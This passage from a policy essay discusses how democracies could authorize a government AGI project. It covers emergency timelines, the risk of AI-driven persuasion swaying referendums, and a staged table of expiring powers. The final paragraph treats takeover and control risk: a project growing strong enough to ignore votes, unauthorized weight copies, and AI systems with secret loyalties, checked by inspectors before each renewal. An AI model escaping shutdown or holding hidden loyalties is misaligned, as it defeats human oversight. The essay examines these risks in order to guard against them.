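of extra takeover risk. If the campaign produced safeguards that cut the project's risk of autocracy from 12 percent to 10, the wait would be worth it even on the planner's own terms. But if the whole 20 percent falls within the next twelve months, a year's delay gives up all 10 points of the project's benefit.

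So the objection is sound when danger is imminent but weak otherwise. Even then, it applies more to some methods than to others, since a legislature can vote within days while a treaty with most of the world would take years. A short deadline may therefore excuse a government for acting without foreign consent at first, but it does not excuse bypassing its own legislature.

Governments can also do much of the work of authorization in advance. Intelsat's founders signed their interim agreements only two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, and left the permanent ones for later. A legislature could debate an AI project now and approve it to begin only if specified evidence of danger appears. Forethought describes a related proposal for a convention that would begin when AI crossed a set capability threshold. The United States would pause frontier development for one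 month while countries drafted treaties. One month is very short, so most of the drafting would have to be finished beforehand.

### Opinion that AI has shaped

Even a timely vote might not be free, because a government could use AI to sway voters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If a government held a referendum after its project had built the world's most persuasive AI, winning would be poor evidence that voters had freely authorized the project.

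Persuasion alone does not invalidate a vote. Voters have long relied on newspapers, parties and advertisements, and a good AI system could help someone with no technical background understand the choice better than a leaflet would. Persuasion becomes worrying when one side controls the strongest systems, or when voters cannot tell who is trying to influence them. A private developer could exploit either situation to defeat regulation as easily as a government could to win approval for a project.

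People should vote on the project before it has systems much more persuasive than everyone else's. This would offer some protection, and it is another reason not to leave approval until later. A law could also forbid the project from using its AI in the campaign and give opponents access to equally capable models. Citizens' assemblies are easier to protect than elections because members can meet in person and question witnesses from both sides. If an assembly run this way reached a very different conclusion from the wider electorate, that would be a reason to hold the vote again.

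### A staged design

A government could ask for powers in stages, starting with those that endanger people least and seeking wider approval for each larger one. The periods below are illustrative.

| Power | Who grants it | Duration | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop one dangerous release | The executive | Two weeks | The order ends |
| To test and block any developer's systems | The legislature | Two years | Ordinary law applies again |
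| To run a public research project with limited computing power and no outside use of its models | Two thirds of the legislature, after a citizens' assembly reports | One year | The project closes, and testing of companies continues |
| To be the only developer of AGI | Voters in every member country, and a treaty body that includes outside countries | One year | The project closes, and nobody may build AGI |

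Under MacAskill's draft, members need two thirds of the votes to amend the treaty, so the United States can veto changes and keep the arrangement as it is. If the treaty instead expired automatically unless two thirds of the votes were cast to continue it, countries with slightly more than a third could end it. The people with the most reason to fear the project could then stop it without a majority.

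Democracies already use expiry dates to control armies. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Britain's Parliament has to renew the law that allows its armed forces to exist. These renewals are usually routine. Congress renewed a surveillance power in the Patriot Act several times before letting it lapse in March 2020. A legislature used to a project might approve it every year without much thought, so a wider body should take over the approval as the project's power grows.

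That wider body could adopt the rule the European Union uses for most of its laws, which requires support from 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population. Worldwide, this rule would prevent any small coalition from renewing the project alone. But China and India together have about 35 percent of the world's people, so they would nearly be able to end it by themselves. Forethought is reasonably reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Letting citizens' assemblies cast part of each country's vote would ease this concern, at least where members could speak safely.

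A minority might also end a project that was preventing a catastrophe. The fallback in the last column limits this danger. When a larger power expires, the narrower ones remain, so companies could not start racing to build AGI as soon as the project closed. The ban would still need inspectors and the cooperation of foreign governments. If a rival state ignored it, members would have to choose between renewing a project they distrusted and accepting that the rival might build AGI first.

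The design works only while the project can be shut down. Before each renewal, inspectors chosen by the renewing body would have to confirm that the shutdown switches work, that nobody has made unauthorized copies of the weights, and that the AI systems have no secret loyalties. The standard of proof should be highest before members vote to give the project the sole right to build AGI, because they could not enforce any later vote if the project became strong enough to ignore them.
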